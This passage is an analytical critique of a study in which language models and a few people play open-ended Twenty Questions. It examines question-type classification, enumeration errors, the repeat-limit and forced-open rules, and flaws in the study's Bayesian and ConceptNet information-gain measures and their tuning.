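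The number of people matters more, because additional games by the same two players can't show how much other players differ. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) shows how large such differences can be in a different task, where people gather information before choosing an answer. The 46 participants completed 100 games each, and their success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, with most between 55% and 67%. Chance alone would give 25%. If all 46 had been equally good, luck would have spread their scores only from about 50% to 72%. A baseline from two of them could have been far too high or too low.

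The four players also had advantages that the models lacked. The authors knew how the game worked and what kinds of objects to expect. The volunteers could learn this over 40 games, whereas a model starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues had eight people play games repeatedly, including Twenty Questions with a list of 157 words, and found that the people improved faster and more steadily than the models in that study. A fairer comparison would report the volunteers' first few games separately or give the models a record of their earlier games.

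The larger human samples all come from games with different rules. AFFORDANCE20Q is the closest in its choice of objects. Five people played a subset of about 300 games and averaged a 64.2% success rate in 10.7 turns. They won more often than every model, but they could see eight possible answers and ask only closed questions. GameArena has more than 2,000 sessions with human players, but they answer the questions or try to outwit the model, so the sessions don't measure how well people guess.

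## Types of question and repeated questions

Success rates and question counts measure how well a guesser did, but not what it asked, so Hutson and colleagues sort questions into five types. Four cover different kinds of knowledge about an object, and the fifth names the object itself.

| Type | Subject | Closed question | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Physical features such as size, shape, color and material | Is it made of metal? | What color is it? |
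| Function | What the object is for | Is it used for communication? | What is it used for? |
| Location | Where people usually find it | Is it typically found indoors? | Where is it found? |
| Category | The class it belongs to | Is it an instrument? | What kind of thing is it? |
| Direct guess | Whether it is one particular object | Is it a table? | Forbidden |

Hutson and colleagues give no example of an open-ended category question, so the one in the table is not theirs. A question's type is separate from its format, since a guesser can ask about the same subject in either format. The direct guess is the only type with no permitted open-ended form, because that form would be "What is the object?"

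The first four types come from earlier research on everyday knowledge about objects. Some of those studies dealt with functions, including Jiang and Riloff's, which supplied the 858 targets, and others with locations, physical attributes or categories. Psychologists who study word meaning use a similar classification. *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning* uses four kinds of feature: taxonomic (a cat is an animal), perceptual (it has fur), functional (it eats food) and encyclopedic (everything else). Where people keep an object would presumably be encyclopedic.

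Other schemes divide questions differently. For GuessWhat?!, the game about objects in photographs, *Visual Dialogue State Tracking for Question Generation* (2019) uses two main types, entity ("Is it a person?") and attribute. Location counts as an attribute, along with color, size, shape, texture and action. Entity questions can name a broad class, such as vehicles, or a narrower one, such as cars. The scheme has no separate type for direct guesses. Such a type is hardly necessary, because a photograph may show three cars, and "Is it a car?" would not identify the target.

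### Questions that fit more than one type

In GuessingGame, the line between a category question and a direct guess is hard to draw. Hutson and colleagues give "Is the object an instrument?" as an example of a category question and "Is the object a table?" as a direct guess, but the two have the same grammatical form. "Instrument" is supposed to name a class and "table" an object, but most nouns do both, since there are many kinds of table. "Is it a container?" narrows the search if the target is a thermos and wins the game if the target is "container", and the checker has to label the question without being told which case applies.

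Other questions combine several subjects. "Is it a kitchen tool?" is about category, location and function at once. "Is it a weapon?" is about both category and function, since what makes something a weapon is largely its use. Hutson and colleagues' example of a repetitive question, "Is it made in Ohio?", mentions a place without asking where one would find the object, and the place of manufacture isn't a physical feature either. The checker must still assign each of these questions one of its five labels.

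Some questions are also hard to classify by format. For example, one of the location questions in the checker's instructions is whether the object is inside or outside. It can't be answered with a yes or a no, but it also doesn't fit the guesser's instructions, which define an open-ended question as one with a large variety of answers.

### How accurate the labels are

To test the checker, Hutson and colleagues hand-labeled 1,000 random questions from their games. The annotators' agreement was 0.88, which means they disagreed on about 120 questions if that is the plain share of matching labels, or on fewer if it is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The researchers then compared three automatic methods with the human labels.

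| Method | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the labels | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| The checker, which had instructions but no training | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Recall is the share of a type's questions that the method finds, and precision is the share of the questions it assigns to a type that belong to that type. Both averages give every type equal weight, however rare it is. The rules classified 82% of the questions correctly but missed many questions of the rarer types.

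RoBERTa's lead over the checker in accuracy means little. Hutson and colleagues trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 200, so one percentage point is two questions. Its lower recall is also uncertain. Only 2.9% of Llama's questions in the standard condition were about location, and if the sample had the same mix, the test set contained about six location questions.

The checker is accurate enough to show that attribute questions were far more common than location questions. It is less reliable for the exact share of location questions, because its overall error rate of 5% is larger than that share. The test also does not show how the annotators handled hard cases. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025), a form published with the paper, the researchers call the annotation guidelines short and say they did not report the full text. They report no test of the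 labels "open-ended" and "closed".

### What Llama asked, and when

The table shows each question type's share of Llama's standard games. The third column, which isn't in the paper, multiplies that share by the average game length of 39.5 turns, counting lost games as 50 turns. The last two columns give the average information gain in standard deviations. The Bayesian measure uses a language model's scores for concepts suggested by the answer, while the other uses matching objects from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.

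| Type | Share of questions | Questions per game | Gain, Bayesian measure | Gain, ConceptNet measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 37.6% | 14.9 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Function | 23.6% | 9.3 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Direct guess | 21.7% | 8.6 | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Category | 14.0% | 5.5 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Location | 2.9% | 1.1 | −0.19 | +0.08 |

Attribute questions rank first on both measures, but most of the other types rank differently on each. Location questions are the least informative type on one measure and the second most informative on the other. Direct guesses are above average on one and below average on the other.

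The reference point seems to be an average that counts all five types equally, because the deviations then cancel out almost exactly. A rare location question would therefore have influenced it as much as thirteen attribute questions. As with the figures for the two formats, the reference point can't be the average over all questions. Measured from that average, the Bayesian advantage of attribute questions would be about 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.19, but the order of the types would stay the same.

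Llama mostly asked about attributes and functions in the early turns, and direct guesses became more common later. Hutson and colleagues interpret this as a change from exploring to testing hypotheses, as one would expect from a sensible guesser. But the later turns come only from games that Llama had not yet won. The researchers note that this makes the later samples smaller, though they are still large because 520 of the 858 games went through all 50 turns without a win. The bigger problem is that Llama was stuck in these games. Its direct guesses at turn 40 may therefore show that it had run out of ideas rather than that it was close to the answer.

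### Sorting questions by what they do

An older method, introduced by the psychologists Mosher and Hornsby in 1966, sorts questions by how many possibilities they cover, regardless of subject. A constraint-seeking question, such as "Does it have four legs?", is about a feature that several candidates share. A hypothesis-scanning question, such as "Is it the dog?", tests a single candidate. *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* (Ruggeri and Feufel, 2015) also uses a third label, pseudoconstraint-seeking, for questions like "Does it bark?", which mention a feature but are equivalent to "Is it the dog?" if the dog is the only candidate that barks.

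In Ruggeri and Feufel's game, which had a list of 20 animals or professions, 22% of seven-year-olds' questions were constraint-seeking, compared with 41% of ten-year-olds' and 72% of adults'. The shares depend heavily on the game. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* cites earlier research in which 80% of fifth graders' questions were constraint-seeking.

Constraint-seeking questions aren't always better. Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015), in *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search*, showed children and young adults ten possible reasons why a man was late for work and asked them to find the real one. If all ten are equally likely, testing one of them has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits, and a question that covers five has an expected gain of 1 bit. But if one reason explains a quarter of all late arrivals, testing it alone has an expected gain of 0.81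 bits and a one-in-four chance of ending the game. On average, 41% of participants' questions were constraint-seeking when the reasons were equally likely, compared with 26% when some were much more likely than others.

The labels can also be misleading for language models. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that, on lists of eight objects, ChatGPT needed about twice as many questions as a player that always halves the list, and a quarter of its questions could not have ruled out any remaining object. Yet 74% of ChatGPT's questions were constraint-seeking, compared with 57% of the halving player's, so ChatGPT looks more mature by this measure. A question like "Is it an animal?" counts as constraint-seeking even when all the remaining objects are animals.

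Mazzaccara and colleagues found the reverse. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to prefer questions that split a list in half. On lists of everyday things, its success rate on the first attempt rose from 51% to 61%, and the average length of its won games fell from 7.5 questions to 5.2. The share of hypothesis-scanning questions rose from 44% to 68%, which a psychologist might consider a step backward. But if these shares describe the same games as the averages, the model asked about three hypothesis-scanning questions per game both before and after training, while constraint-seeking questions fell from about four to fewer than two (this calculation isn't in their paper). The share of narrow questions rose because the model asked fewer wasteful broad ones.

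The five types don't distinguish broad questions from narrow ones. "Is it used for cooking?" and "Is it used to pull corks out of bottles?" are both function questions, but the first covers hundreds of objects and the second covers little besides the corkscrew. The older scheme separates these two, but it treats "Is it metal?" and "Is it used for cooking?" as the same kind of question, so it can't show that a guesser never asks about location. It also has no place for most open-ended questions. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* describes research in which four- and five-year-olds asked "What does it eat?" about an unfamiliar animal and "What is it for?" about an unfamiliar artifact. The children chose the right subject for each kind of thing, but the labels "constraint-seeking" and "hypothesis-scanning" don't record that choice.

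The older scheme is also harder to use without a candidate list. In a second experiment, Ruggeri and Lombrozo gave participants no list of reasons. They counted a question as hypothesis-scanning if a yes would have revealed a cause about as specific as the true one. Two people applying this rule almost always agreed. But the researchers had to drop the pseudoconstraint label, because without a complete set of candidates nobody can tell whether only one of them has a feature. The label would have to be dropped for GuessingGame too. If every direct guess counted as hypothesis-scanning and every other question as constraint-seeking, 78% of Llama's questions would be constraint-seeking, slightly more than ChatGPT's share, even though Llama lost most of its games.

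### Games limited to one type

Hutson and colleagues also had Llama play games in which it could ask only one type of question besides direct guesses, with and without the forced-open rule.

| Questions allowed besides direct guesses | Success rate, either format | Success rate, forced-open |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 39.4% | 97.4% |
| Attribute only | 35.8% | 70.2% |
| Function only | 31.0% | 63.6% |
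| Location only | 18.4% | 53.5% |

Without the forced-open rule, Llama did almost as well with attribute questions alone as with all types. The difference of 3.6 percentage points could be chance if we treat the two sets of games as independent. The small difference reflects how Llama combines question types as much as how useful attribute questions are, because a guesser that combined types well should have lost more from being limited to one. The experiments had no category-only condition, so they can't show how category questions rank against the other types.

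Question format affected the success rate more than question type. The forced-open rule raised the success rate by 33 to 35 points for each type, while the best and worst types differed by about 17 points. Llama won more games when it could ask only open-ended questions about location than when it could ask any question.

Hutson and colleagues suggest that the types come in this order because most objects have only one or two functions or usual places but many attributes to ask about. Research on how people describe objects gives this some support. *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities* uses a collection of features that students listed for 541 things. Of the nine kinds of feature in the sorting scheme, seven are perceptual, such as color, parts, smell and sound, and only one is functional. However, most of the perceptual kinds contained few features, so having more kinds of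 attribute doesn't necessarily mean there is much more to learn.

A shortage of questions is a better explanation for open-ended questions than for closed ones. There may be only one good way to ask where an object is found, but there are dozens of closed questions about location, one for each room, building and workplace. A guesser limited to closed questions won't run out of these, though most of them get a no and rule out very little. If a shortage of questions were the main reason for the differences, attributes should have had their greatest advantage in the forced-open games, where one or two answers cover what there is to know about location. But their lead over location was about the same in both settings, at 17.4 points and 16.7. Their lead over function grew from 4.8 points to 6.6, too small a change to tell us much.

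Questions about attributes may simply reveal more per answer. Many different objects are found in a kitchen, so even a complete answer about location leaves many possibilities. One could test this by comparing the gain from only the first question of each type, before any guesser could run out of new questions of that type. The choice of targets can't explain why questions about attributes did better than questions about function, because Jiang and Riloff compiled their list from objects with a typical use.

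The forced-open results also suggest that different types work well together. Llama lost 29.8% of attribute-only games, 36.4% of function-only games and 46.5% of location-only games. If these losses were unrelated, Llama would lose all three games about the same object only 5% of the time, since 0.298 × 0.364 × 0.465 = 0.05. In reality, an object that is hard to identify by one type is probably harder than average by the others, so the figure should be higher. Yet in a single game with all types allowed, Llama lost just 2.6% of the time. Knowing both the function and the location of an object seems to be worth more than having a separate chance with each, though the games with all types also allowed category questions. (This comparison isn't in the paper.)

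### Enumeration

Hutson and colleagues noticed that their guessers often asked several nearly identical narrow questions in a row, which they call enumeration. In their example, the guesser asks whether the object is made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Enumeration was the most common error they found and the one most likely to lose the game, and guessers who started doing it often continued.

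These questions are poor partly because they are narrow. If an object were equally likely to come from any of the 50 US states, asking about one of them would have an expected gain of 0.14 bits. Even a yes would be of little use, because almost any kind of object could be made in Ohio. The oracle may also have no sensible answer, since it is given only the kind of object, such as an abacus, and abacuses come from many places.

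The table shows what percentage of each guesser's questions were enumerations. The repeat limit here bans two questions of the same type in a row.

| Guesser | Standard | Repeat limit | Forced-open | Forced-open with repeat limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.4% | 1.3% | 3.6% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 16.5% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 0.0% |

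Hutson and colleagues don't say exactly how they counted enumerations. A question must have to do more than repeat a type to count, because only 23.7% counted in Llama's attribute-only games, where every question was about an attribute or was a direct guess. The rates were much higher in the function-only (44.4%) and location-only (48.0%) games. The researchers think this is because there are fewer ways to ask about function and location, but one would also expect high rates from a guesser that tries one room after another because each answer is no.

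Enumeration doesn't explain why some models did better than others, since Gemini had the highest rate of the three in the standard condition and also won the most games. The turns Llama wasted on enumeration also seem too few to explain its losses. Even if all of its enumerations had occurred in games it lost, they would have taken up only about ten of the 50 turns in each. Ten more useful turns would have helped, but Llama had failed to win with the other 40. Enumeration may instead result from settling on the wrong idea or failing to come up with a new subject.

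*Visual Dialogue State Tracking for Question Generation* reports that in about 22% of the human GuessWhat?! dialogues, players similarly asked about one category after another until they got a yes, then asked about attributes. That is reasonable when a photograph shows only a few kinds of object. In Ruggeri and Lombrozo's game without a list, people followed a hypothesis-scanning question with a constraint-seeking one 20% of the time after a no, compared with 6% after a yes. They were thus more likely to broaden the search after a no, but they still usually tried another specific reason.

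Newer models have related problems. In a game by Gao and colleagues, a model tries to work out a research paper's main idea. The weaker of the six models tested either stayed with one direction for too long or moved among too many. Three of the six made almost no progress in the last 70 of their 100 questions. A rule that forces variety might help a model that gets stuck on one direction, but it could hurt one that already changes direction too often.

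### What the repeat limit changed

Hutson and colleagues found that the average information gain fell sharply as Llama asked more questions of the same type in a row. They therefore tried the repeat limit, which raised Llama's success rate from 39.4% to 80.0% and cut the average length of its won games from 23.3 questions to 12.6. The limit gave Llama no new information about objects, so its poor results in the standard condition were partly due to its questioning strategy.

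The repeat limit also raised the share of open-ended questions from 5.9% to 41.8%, although it doesn't restrict format. The researchers don't explain why. One possible reason is that a guesser that has to change the subject has no specific idea to test yet. After "Is it metal?" it can easily continue with "Is it plastic?", but when it turns to function, the natural first question is "What is it used for?" Since open-ended questions alone produced an even larger improvement, they, rather than variety, could account for much of the improvement under the repeat limit.

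The limit also spaces out direct guesses, as it did in Gemini's forced-open games, and this may account for some of the improvement. It blocks some sensible sequences too, such as asking about an object's material and then its size, because both are attributes. A guesser could still enumerate by alternating between two types, though the low rates in the table suggest this was rare.

GPT-4o's forced-open games come closest to testing variety alone. Adding the repeat limit barely changed the share of open-ended questions (from 73.7% to 72.1%), and the success rate went from 98.5% to 97.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Variety therefore had no visible benefit when format stayed the same. But GPT-4o was already winning nearly every game and hardly ever enumerated, so the limit had very little to improve. Llama's forced-open games are also inconclusive. It lost about 22 of them without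 a limit, 16 with the limit, and 7 with a looser limit that allowed two questions of the same type in a row. The looser limit probably helped a little, perhaps because it lets the guesser follow up on an answer before switching to another type of question.

GPT-4o's success rate with the repeat limit but without the forced-open rule would be more useful, but Hutson and colleagues don't report it. Only 11.9% of its questions in those games were open-ended, so any large improvement over its standard success rate of 64.1% would have come mostly from variety or from spacing out the direct guesses. For Llama, one could separate the two effects by adding the repeat limit to games that allow only closed questions.

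## Scoring a question without a candidate list

GuessingGame has no candidate list to narrow down, so Hutson and colleagues use two other measures to score how much each question helped. Their Bayesian measure tracks a belief about concepts, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". Their ConceptNet measure filters the objects in a public database of everyday facts. Both work on the transcript of a finished game, so they can score any guesser, including a person. But the researchers acknowledge that neither measure shows what the guesser believed, or whether it had coherent beliefs at all.

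### A belief about concepts

The Bayesian measure needs a fourth language model, the interpreter, which takes no part in the game. After each turn, it reads the latest question and answer and lists up to five concepts that the answer supports or contradicts. Each concept gets a score r between −1 (strong evidence against) and 1 (strong evidence for). If the score is negative, the program reverses both the concept and the sign, so "plastic" with −0.8 becomes "not plastic" with 0.8. Hutson and colleagues used a Gemini model as the interpreter and set its temperature to 0.3 so that it would give much the same list each time. (The limit of five comes from their description and does not appear in the instructions they print.)

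The belief gives each concept a share, and the shares add up to 1. At the start of a game, the belief is empty. After each answer, every concept c gets a weight:

w(c) = bₜ(c) × e^(αr) if c is already in the belief

w(c) = e^(αr) if c is new

Here bₜ(c) is the concept's share before the answer, and α, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly an answer counts. A concept missing from the interpreter's output keeps its old share as its weight. Dividing each weight by the total gives the new shares, bₜ₊₁(c). A pruning step removes concepts with too little support.

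The information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one:

IGₜ = Σ bₜ₊₁(c) × log [bₜ₊₁(c) / bₜ(c)]

This divergence measures how far a probability distribution has moved. It is never negative, and it is zero if nothing has changed. If a guesser has eight equally likely objects and an answer eliminates four, the probability of each remaining object doubles, so the divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. That equals the fall in entropy, but the two measures can differ. If a guesser thinks an object is 90% likely to be metal and 10% likely to be wood, and an answer reverses the two figures, the entropy does not change, but the divergence is 2.5 bits. This favors the divergence as a measure, since an answer that overturns a belief is surely informative.

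The formula divides by zero for a concept that wasn't in the old belief, so Hutson and colleagues replace any old share smaller than ε = 10⁻¹² with ε. This substitution largely determines the size of the gain.

### Working through one answer

In the paper's example, the oracle describes the object as shiny and metallic, and the interpreter returns metal (0.9), steel (0.7) and aluminum (0.6). Hutson and colleagues end the calculation there. The table shows the remaining steps, except pruning, for a belief that already contains three other concepts with equal shares. The gain is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

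| Concept | Old share | Weight | New share | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 0 | 2.46 | 33.7% | 8.95 |
| Steel | 0 | 2.01 | 27.6% | 7.27 |
| Aluminum | 0 | 1.82 | 25.0% | 6.55 |
| Each of the three older concepts | 33.3% | 0.33 | 4.6% | −0.09 |
| Total | 100% | 7.30 | 100% | 22.5 |

The new concepts now hold 86% of the belief, and the gain is 22.5 nats. Almost all of it comes from ε. The formula counts each new concept's old share as 10⁻¹², as if the concept had been all but impossible a moment earlier. If ε were 10⁻⁶, the same answer would gain 10.6 nats, and nothing about the question or the object favors one value over the other. (These figures, and the others below that apply the printed formula, are this reference's own calculations.)

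A gain of 22.5 nats is 32.5 bits. Identifying one of 858 equally likely objects takes only 9.74 bits, so the answer can't have removed that much uncertainty about the object. Uncertainty about the concepts actually increased, as the belief spread from three concepts to six and its entropy rose from 1.58 bits to 2.15, even though the researchers write that the measure increases when the belief becomes more focused.

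One reason is that the concepts don't exclude one another. A steel object is also a metal object, but the shares must add up to 1, so a larger share for "steel" leaves less for "metal" and the other concepts. A concept's share therefore can't be the probability that the concept applies to the object.

### New concepts and old ones

The same formula gives very different scores to different kinds of answer:

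| Effect of the answer | Gain in nats |
|---|---|
| First answer of a game, with one to five concepts | 26.0 to 27.6 |
| Adds "metal", "steel" and "aluminum", as above | 22.5 |
| Adds "not a table" with a score of 0.9 | 19.0 |
| Adds one barely relevant concept with a score of 0.01 | 13.2 |
| Supports one of three equally weighted old concepts with a score of 0.9 | 0.1 |

As printed, the measure depends mostly on whether an answer introduces new concepts. A new concept enters with a weight of at least 1, as much as all the old concepts combined. Even a concept that the interpreter considers almost irrelevant therefore takes about half of the belief, while strong support for an old concept has little effect.

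The third row could come from a wrong direct guess. If 858 objects are equally likely, ruling out "table" removes only about 0.002 bits of uncertainty, but the formula scores this nearly as high as learning that the object is metal. This may partly explain why direct guesses scored above average on the Bayesian measure and below average on the ConceptNet measure.

Contradictions also produce large gains. If an early answer suggests that the object is plastic and a later one denies it, the program adds "not plastic" as a new concept, while "plastic" stays in the belief with a smaller share. A change of wording could have the same effect, because "metal" and "metallic" are different concepts unless the program merges them. Hutson and colleagues describe no step that does this. Jiang and colleagues included one in a different tool, which writes rules about what objects can do. The tool uses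 a language model to check each new property against a list of accepted ones and replace synonyms.

Counting the new concepts in an answer is a reasonable but imperfect way to judge a question. An answer that raises something new is often more useful than one that confirms what the guesser already knew. But if the guesser asks about color and the oracle replies that the object is usually black but may be silver or white, the answer adds three concepts and rules out very little.

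### Pruning and the published averages

Hutson and colleagues set the pruning threshold at 35%, which their paper lets readers interpret in two ways. The main text describes it as a cutoff for each concept's share. No concept reaches 35% in the worked example, so this cutoff would remove every concept. The belief would be empty again, and the next answer would be scored like the first answer of a game. If the program prunes before it calculates the gain, it would have nothing left to score.

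The appendix instead refers to the percentage of the belief that the program prunes. On that reading, the program might drop the weakest concepts as long as they total no more than 35% of the belief. It would then drop the three older concepts, and the gain, if calculated afterward, would rise to 26.5 nats. Neither reading would make the measure less sensitive to new concepts.

The published results, however, don't fit the printed formula well. A chart of the average gain for runs of same-type questions shows values between about 0.5 and 2.25. Without pruning, any answer that adds a new concept should score at least 6.8 nats. Averages this low would require at least two thirds of the answers to add nothing new, which is hard to believe when the interpreter writes concepts in its own words. The formula also doesn't explain why the gain fell so sharply when a guesser repeated a type of question,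 since "not made in Ohio" and then "not made in New York" could both score highly.

Perhaps pruning removed many new concepts before scoring, or the program handles them differently from the formula, or the chart uses another scale. The researchers have released their code, so running it on a few transcripts would settle the question. For now, the criticism above applies to the printed formula and may not apply to the program that produced the results.

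### Filtering objects with ConceptNet

The ConceptNet measure needs no interpreter. ConceptNet stores facts as links between an object and a concept, such as that a knife has the property "sharp" or that people use a knife for cutting. The measure starts with all the objects in the database, not just the 858 in the game, and narrows them down after each answer:

1. A small language model turns the oracle's answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It does the same for every concept in ConceptNet.
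2. The program compares the answer with each concept by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. It keeps the concepts that score at least 0.60.
3. It keeps every remaining object with a link to at least one of those concepts and drops the others.

If Dₜ is the set of objects before the answer and Dₜ₊₁ the set after it, the information gain in bits is

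IGₜ = log₂ (|Dₜ| / |Dₜ₊₁|)

An answer that cuts 8,000 objects to 1,000 gains 3 bits. Unlike the Bayesian measure, this measure has a clear meaning, which is the fall in entropy if all the remaining objects are equally likely. It also takes less compute.

In the third step, an object needs a link to only one of the matching concepts to remain, so a more informative answer can produce a smaller gain. Suppose 1,000 objects remain, of which 160 are metal and 100 are shiny, including 40 that are both. If the answer matches only "metal", 160 objects remain and the gain is 2.6 bits. If it matches both "metal" and "shiny", 220 remain and the gain falls to 2.2 bits. Keeping only objects with both links would leave 40, for a gain of 4.6 bits. But that stricter rule would eliminate any object for which ConceptNet lacks one of the links, so the lenient rule is a reasonable way to cope with an incomplete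 database.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses the answer without the question. If the guesser asks "Is it metal?" and the oracle says only "No", the answer has nothing to match with a concept. Hutson and colleagues don't explain what happens then. Applied literally, the third step would drop every object and make the gain infinite, so the program presumably does something else. The problem could affect many turns, because nearly all of Llama's questions in the standard condition were closed.

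A fuller answer, such as "No, it isn't made of metal", may not help, because it is more closely related to metal than to most other concepts. If the program matches the answer to "metal", it will keep the metal objects, which the answer rules out. The researchers mention more generally that cosine similarity may miss subtle differences between answers.

The method doesn't check that the hidden object is still in the set. If ConceptNet had no link between "abacus" and "wood", for example, the answer "wood and beads" could eliminate the abacus and still count as a gain. Later answers would then narrow down a set of wrong objects. Because the set can only shrink, the program can never restore the abacus, and no answer can have a negative gain that would reveal the mistake. Hutson and colleagues don't report how often the hidden object was still in the set at the end, although this would be easy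 to do because whoever scores the game knows the object.

They warn that ConceptNet has limited coverage of unusual objects and those with several functions, and that some of its links are missing or unreliable. Work by Jiang and colleagues suggests that this is an obstacle even with everyday objects. They took objects from the same source as GuessingGame and looked up their properties in a larger collection that combines ConceptNet with six other databases. The entries tended to be too generic, so they had a language model propose more properties and people decide which applied.

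### Do higher scores go with shorter games?

Hutson and colleagues test the measures by checking whether games with a higher average gain per question are shorter. They use Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is −1 if the game with the higher average gain is always the shorter one, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the results for the Bayesian measure.

| Guesser | Standard | Repeat limit | Forced-open |
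|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.63 | −0.69 | −0.51 |
| GPT-4o | −0.33 | Not reported | −0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | −0.43 | Not reported | −0.47 |
| Two of the paper's authors | −0.95 | | |
| Two volunteers | −0.90 | | |

The paper gives a correlation of −0.21 for the ConceptNet measure in the text, but −0.25 in a table. The researchers also write that a higher gain goes with greater accuracy, but they don't publish a correlation between gain and winning. They also don't publish each guesser's average gain, so readers can't use either measure to check whether GPT-4o asked more informative questions than Llama.

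The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the average gain is the total gain divided by the length of the game. Suppose a useless measure gives 1 point to the first question of every game and 0 to all the others. The average is 1/5 in a game of five turns and 1/50 in a game of fifty, so shorter games always have the higher average and the correlation is −1. A strong correlation therefore doesn't rule out a useless measure, although one would expect it from a perfect measure too. If finding the object always takes 9.74 bits, a perfect measure averages 9.74/T bits per turn in a won game of T turns.

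The printed Bayesian formula can behave much like the useless measure. Because the belief starts empty, the first answer scores about 27 nats whatever the question was. If every later answer only supports old concepts and scores 0.1, a five-turn game averages 5.5 nats per question and a fifty-turn game averages 0.6. The shorter game scores much higher even though the questions in both games were equally informative by the measure's own standard.

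This effect should be strongest in short games, where the first answer makes up more of the average, and that may help explain the very high correlations for people. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's won games in the forced-open condition were even shorter on average than the volunteers' won games, but the correlation was only −0.51.

Hutson and colleagues instead suggest that the measure captures how informative a question is in general, rather than some uncertainty specific to language models, because it works even better for people than for language models. In their limitations section, they call this evidence preliminary and say they haven't established that the measure agrees with human judgment or works outside GuessingGame. The more cautious version is right, because four people played the human games and dividing by game length could produce much of the correlation.

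### The survival model

The researchers also fit an accelerated failure time model, a kind of survival model that estimates how some factor stretches or shortens the time until an event. Here the event is a correct guess, and the model has the form

ln T = constant + β × z + random variation

where T is the number of turns and z is the information gain in standard deviations. Raising z by 1 multiplies the expected number of turns by e^β. For the Bayesian measure, β is −0.57, and e^−0.57 is 0.57, so a gain one standard deviation higher goes with a game 43% shorter. For the ConceptNet measure, β is −0.21 and the game is 19% shorter. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 30% to 54% and 14% to 24%, which are not in the paper.

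The abstract presents the 43% reduction as an effect of higher gain, but the model shows only a correlation. An easy object, such as one with an unusual material or function, may produce both distinctive answers and a quick win, whoever asks the questions. Comparing several games about the same object could reduce this problem, but GuessingGame has only one game per object in each condition.

It is also unclear which games the comparison covers. A Spearman correlation of −0.63 over all 858 games would have a p-value far smaller than the published 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. Assuming the usual significance test, the published value corresponds to a sample of about 110. The p-value for the ConceptNet measure corresponds to about 2,000 data points, or about 1,400 if the correlation is −0.25. The two measures seem to come from samples of very different sizes, so the comparison between them is less direct than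 it appears.

A better test would use the gain from only the first few questions to predict how many more turns the game will take, so that the game's length doesn't affect the average. Another would compare the scores with people's judgments of which of two questions was more informative at a given point. Hutson and colleagues suggest checking the interpreter against relevance scores written by people, and trying other interpreters or several at once.

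### How the settings were chosen

The Bayesian measure has two adjustable settings, α and the pruning threshold. Hutson and colleagues tried 21 combinations on 40 games and looked for a strong negative correlation between average gain and game length.

| Pruning threshold | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.30 |
| 15% | −0.75 | −0.31 | +0.10 |
| 25% | −0.55 | −0.76 | −0.47 |
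| 35% | −0.29 | −0.78 | −0.61 |
| 45% | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.56 |
| 55% | +0.49 | +0.18 | +0.71 |
| 65% | +0.49 | +0.45 | +0.74 |

The researchers chose α = 1 and a threshold of 35%, the combination with the strongest negative correlation in the table. The correlation is positive in nine of the 21 combinations, which would mean that longer games had more informative questions. They attribute the large positive values at α = 2 to overconfidence, because the belief concentrates on too few concepts. They describe α = 1 as stable, but its correlation weakens from −0.63 with no threshold to −0.31 at 15%, then strengthens to −0.76 at 25%.

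This makes the later correlations harder to interpret. The researchers describe the 40 games as held out, so the −0.63 for Llama's standard games is presumably not just a product of having picked the best of 21 results, and it suggests that the relationship carries over to new games. But because the measure was adjusted until it correlated with short games, that correlation isn't independent proof that it measures information. The theory gives no reason to set the threshold at 35% rather than 65%, yet the choice determines whether the informative questions seem to be in the short games or the long ones.

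The main setting in the ConceptNet measure is how similar an answer and a concept must be to count as a match. The researchers tried seven values from 0.55 to 0.85. Only 0.60, the one they adopted, gave a statistically significant coefficient in the survival model (β = −0.233, p = 0.017). If the measure had no effect, seven independent tests would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. At 0.55 and 0.85, the coefficients were positive, though not significantly so.

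The test may also have favored 0.60, because the published correlation and p-value for that value fit a sample of about 135 games, while those for the other six values fit samples of 50. The paper does not mention a difference in sample size. With 50 games, the correlation of −0.253 for 0.60 would have had a p-value of about 0.08 instead of the published 0.003. The later result, with β = −0.21 and a much smaller p-value, is stronger evidence that the ConceptNet measure is related to game length, though weakly.

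### Other ways to replace the list

A designer can have a language model propose the possible objects instead of using concepts or a database. Choudhury and colleagues do this to help a guesser choose its next question. The model lists hypotheses that fit the conversation so far, and these serve as a temporary candidate list. Two hypotheses about who or what the target is exclude each other, unlike "metal" and "steel", so their probabilities are easy to interpret.

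The difficulty is getting a good set of hypotheses. When the researchers drew 200 independently from a model, most of the probability fell on a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. A question that separated van Gogh from the rest would then seem much more informative than it was. The model can also propose hypotheses that contradict earlier answers. In one example, GPT-4o-mini proposed two women after an answer had established that the target was male. Checking each hypothesis against the earlier answers can remove such mistakes, but it can't add names that the model didn't generate.

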